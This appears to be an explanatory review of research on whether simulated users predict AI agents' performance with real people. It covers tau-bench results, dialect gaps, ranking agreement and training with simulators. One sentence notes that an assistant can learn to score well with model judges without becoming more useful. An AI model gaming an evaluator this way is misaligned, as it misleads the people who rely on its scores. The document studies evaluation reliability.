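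This may be because people and GPT-4o wrote differently when playing customers. In the air purifier task, one person answered a request for identification with a name and a postcode, gave other details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. Over all the tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

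To compare simulators, the researchers built an index from six components, each scored out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour. If a feature, such as the percentage of very short messages, has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Equal values score 100, while a pair such as 1.0 and 29.0 scores about 7. The fifth component compares the agent's pass rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that the simulator and people give the agent afterwards. The index is the average of all six. In the table, "other people" shows how closely separate groups of participants resembled each other.

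| Component | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. But the agent's success with GPT-4o was closer to its success with real users, even though GPT-4o's messages were much less like theirs. The agent's success is what matters most for a benchmark score, so a simulator can score higher on the index without better predicting how an agent will do.

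Asking a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. In a small test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

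The automatic check also agreed poorly with users' judgements of the agent. Users judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and considered the task a failure or only partly done in 33% of those that passed. The association between the two measures was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is weak, as was the link between Hanabi players' ratings and their scores. When the two disagree, either the user or the check could be wrong. A customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order, and the check may reject an acceptable solution that the task's designers hadn't considered. Later audits have also found errors in some of tau-bench's tasks and answers.

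Simulated ratings cannot easily replace human ratings. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

### An inflated score and a changed order

Zhou and colleagues tested only GPT-5.2 with people. They repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but without human customers. Their results show that simulators can overestimate an agent's performance, but not that simulators rank agents incorrectly.

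Suppose agent A leads agent B by $d$ points with simulated customers, and the simulator inflates their scores by $b_A$ and $b_B$ points. With people, A's lead is

$$d-(b_A-b_B)$$

Suppose agent A passes 78% of tasks with simulated users and 64% with real people, while agent B passes 74% in simulation. B does better than A with real people only if its score drops by less than 10 points. That could happen if B is better at getting information out of customers who don't volunteer it.

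Seshadri and colleagues also used a single agent, GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Before bringing in people, they changed only the model that played the customer, on all 115 retail tasks:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 |

The agent scored almost 9 points higher with an easier customer. Two developers who tested equally good agents with different simulated customers could easily conclude that one agent was better.

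The choice of simulated user may affect some measures more than others. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) scored an agent on a coding task with five simulated users. The agent's productivity score varied only from 54.7 to 58.1, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5.

### Which people the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent had passed it in five earlier runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

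The difference of about 5 points hides larger ones in both directions. If $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the average gap is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

which came to 15.1 points. On the tasks that the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those it had passed in three runs out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time.

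Part of this pattern would probably appear even with a perfect simulator, because the study seems to have used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Some of the "hardest" tasks may therefore have been ordinary ones that the agent failed by chance, in which case it would also have done better on them in new simulated conversations.

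Comparisons between groups of participants are less affected, because everybody's tasks came from the same 18. The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Average gap from simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

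The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The difference between the two American groups was significant when the researchers included all ages and adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The speakers of Standard American English were all White and the AAVE speakers were all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

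A simulator produces one success rate for all customers. If two agents differ in how well they understand a dialect, which one ranks higher could depend on which customers they serve.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively.

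Some of those human errors may be due to the experiment, because people in both tau-bench studies acted out a script. A participant who forgets half the script fails the task, but a real customer is less likely to forget why they contacted the shop. The low success rates with people may therefore exaggerate how much simulators inflate an agent's score.

*UserRL* (2025) found that models tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones. But the real users were five doctoral students in computer science, who are probably much better than the average customer at working with a language model.

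Some tests leave out the user. In a medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, language models did well when they received the cases directly, but much worse when members of the public described the cases and asked for advice. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict those failures. A model's medical knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention.

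### Ranking several agents

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) says that changing the simulator can change how models rank and lead to disagreement with human judgments. However, two of the three studies it cites are the tau-bench studies above, which tested only one agent with people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) address the question of order directly in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner. A simulator then played that user with another agent, starting from the person's original request.

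Another model labelled each of the user's reactions. A session's score is

$$N_{\text{accept}}+N_{\text{stop}}-N_{\text{correct}}-N_{\text{reject}}$$

where each $N$ counts reactions of that kind. The researchers added up the reactions for each agent, adjusted for their number and ranked the agents. They compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions, using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With four agents there are six pairs, so a single disagreement gives $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

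The researchers tested six simulators on agreement with the real ranking, similarity to users as a group, and faithfulness to the particular user. A simulator from SimulatorArena, an earlier benchmark, agreed best with the real ranking, while the researchers' own simulator was best on the other two measures. As with GPT-4o in tau-bench, the most lifelike simulator wasn't the most useful for evaluation.

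However, the ranking from real users is only an indirect measure of their opinions. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so it may have made the same mistakes in both. The formula also gives an agent credit when the user stops, although people sometimes stop because they have given up.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately spoiled their simulated users in ten ways. For example, they told some users to favour a particular agent and others to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. None of the three detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks, and their combined scores were even higher for users who approved broken work than for normal users. A simulator chosen by these measures could therefore still rank agents badly.

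SimulatorArena also supplied 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, along with the people's ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used these to test how closely simulators' ratings match people's. Simulators trained with the paper's method came closer than simulators given only written instructions. But people wrote the user messages in these conversations, so the result doesn't show how an assistant would perform if the simulators wrote them.

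### Training with a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users as training partners. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the gains from this training carry over to real users. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, far weaker than today's leading models. One copy trained with a language model instructed to act as a user, and the other with the same language model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The same model judges scored each conversation for both copies.

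The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to each simulator:

| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks. Each person saw replies from two of the three assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had gained 20 points in simulation but showed no measurable gain with people, winning 50.6% of its comparisons with the original (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

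The role-playing simulator would have been of little help in choosing between the two trained assistants, because it scored them 0.2 points apart while people clearly preferred one of them. The fine-tuned simulator did separate the two, but it still scored the assistant trained by role-play 12 points above the original. The rankings weren't reversed, since people didn't clearly prefer any assistant that had scored lower in simulation.

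The model judges may explain part of the lost gain, since an assistant can learn to score well with a judge without becoming more useful. They are less likely to explain the difference between the two trained assistants, which had the same judges. Suh and colleagues attribute that difference to the simulated users. The role-playing model writes clear, cooperative follow-ups, so an assistant trained with it gets little experience of users who are vague or withhold information. In a related test with the fine-tuned simulator, an assistant trained by role-play fell further behind as the conversation went on.

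The researchers tried to improve the role-playing simulator in three ways and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, where an assistant writes the next reply in a real conversation and model judges mark it against a checklist. Training with the basic role-playing simulator gave a win rate of 55.4% over the original assistant. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. Using a larger language model brought no significant further gain. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators reached 68.4%, or 75.0% when the simulator was larger. WildBench's conversations come from WildChat users, which may favour assistants trained with simulators fine-tuned on WildChat. People didn't test any of these additional versions.

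Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't make a simulator suitable for every task. UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, well below the best general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent when it was supposed to play the customer. A tau-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, and the researchers suspect that small specialised models don't follow them well enough.

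*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* keeps the general-purpose model and varies its instructions. A program writes personas, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older customer. An automated search then improves the program by comparing the resulting conversations with real ones on 19 features, including message length and how often the user objects. In a blind test, annotators judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

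The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent on successful customer-service conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from a mixture that included the personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first copy completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 23% improvement. If the two agents had about the same number of chats, the standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points, so the raw difference could be due to chance. The advantage was larger in a comparison that allowed for differences between tasks, where the agent trained with personas had about twice the odds of success.

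The live test didn't include the agent as it was before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether either kind of training helped. A language model also suggested to the people what they might say next and how they might behave. They could ignore the suggestions, but having them may have made people act more like the personas than ordinary customers would.

Testing a trained agent with several unfamiliar simulators is cheaper than recruiting people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a user simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine held-out simulated users. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred, but they tested only three assistants with people.
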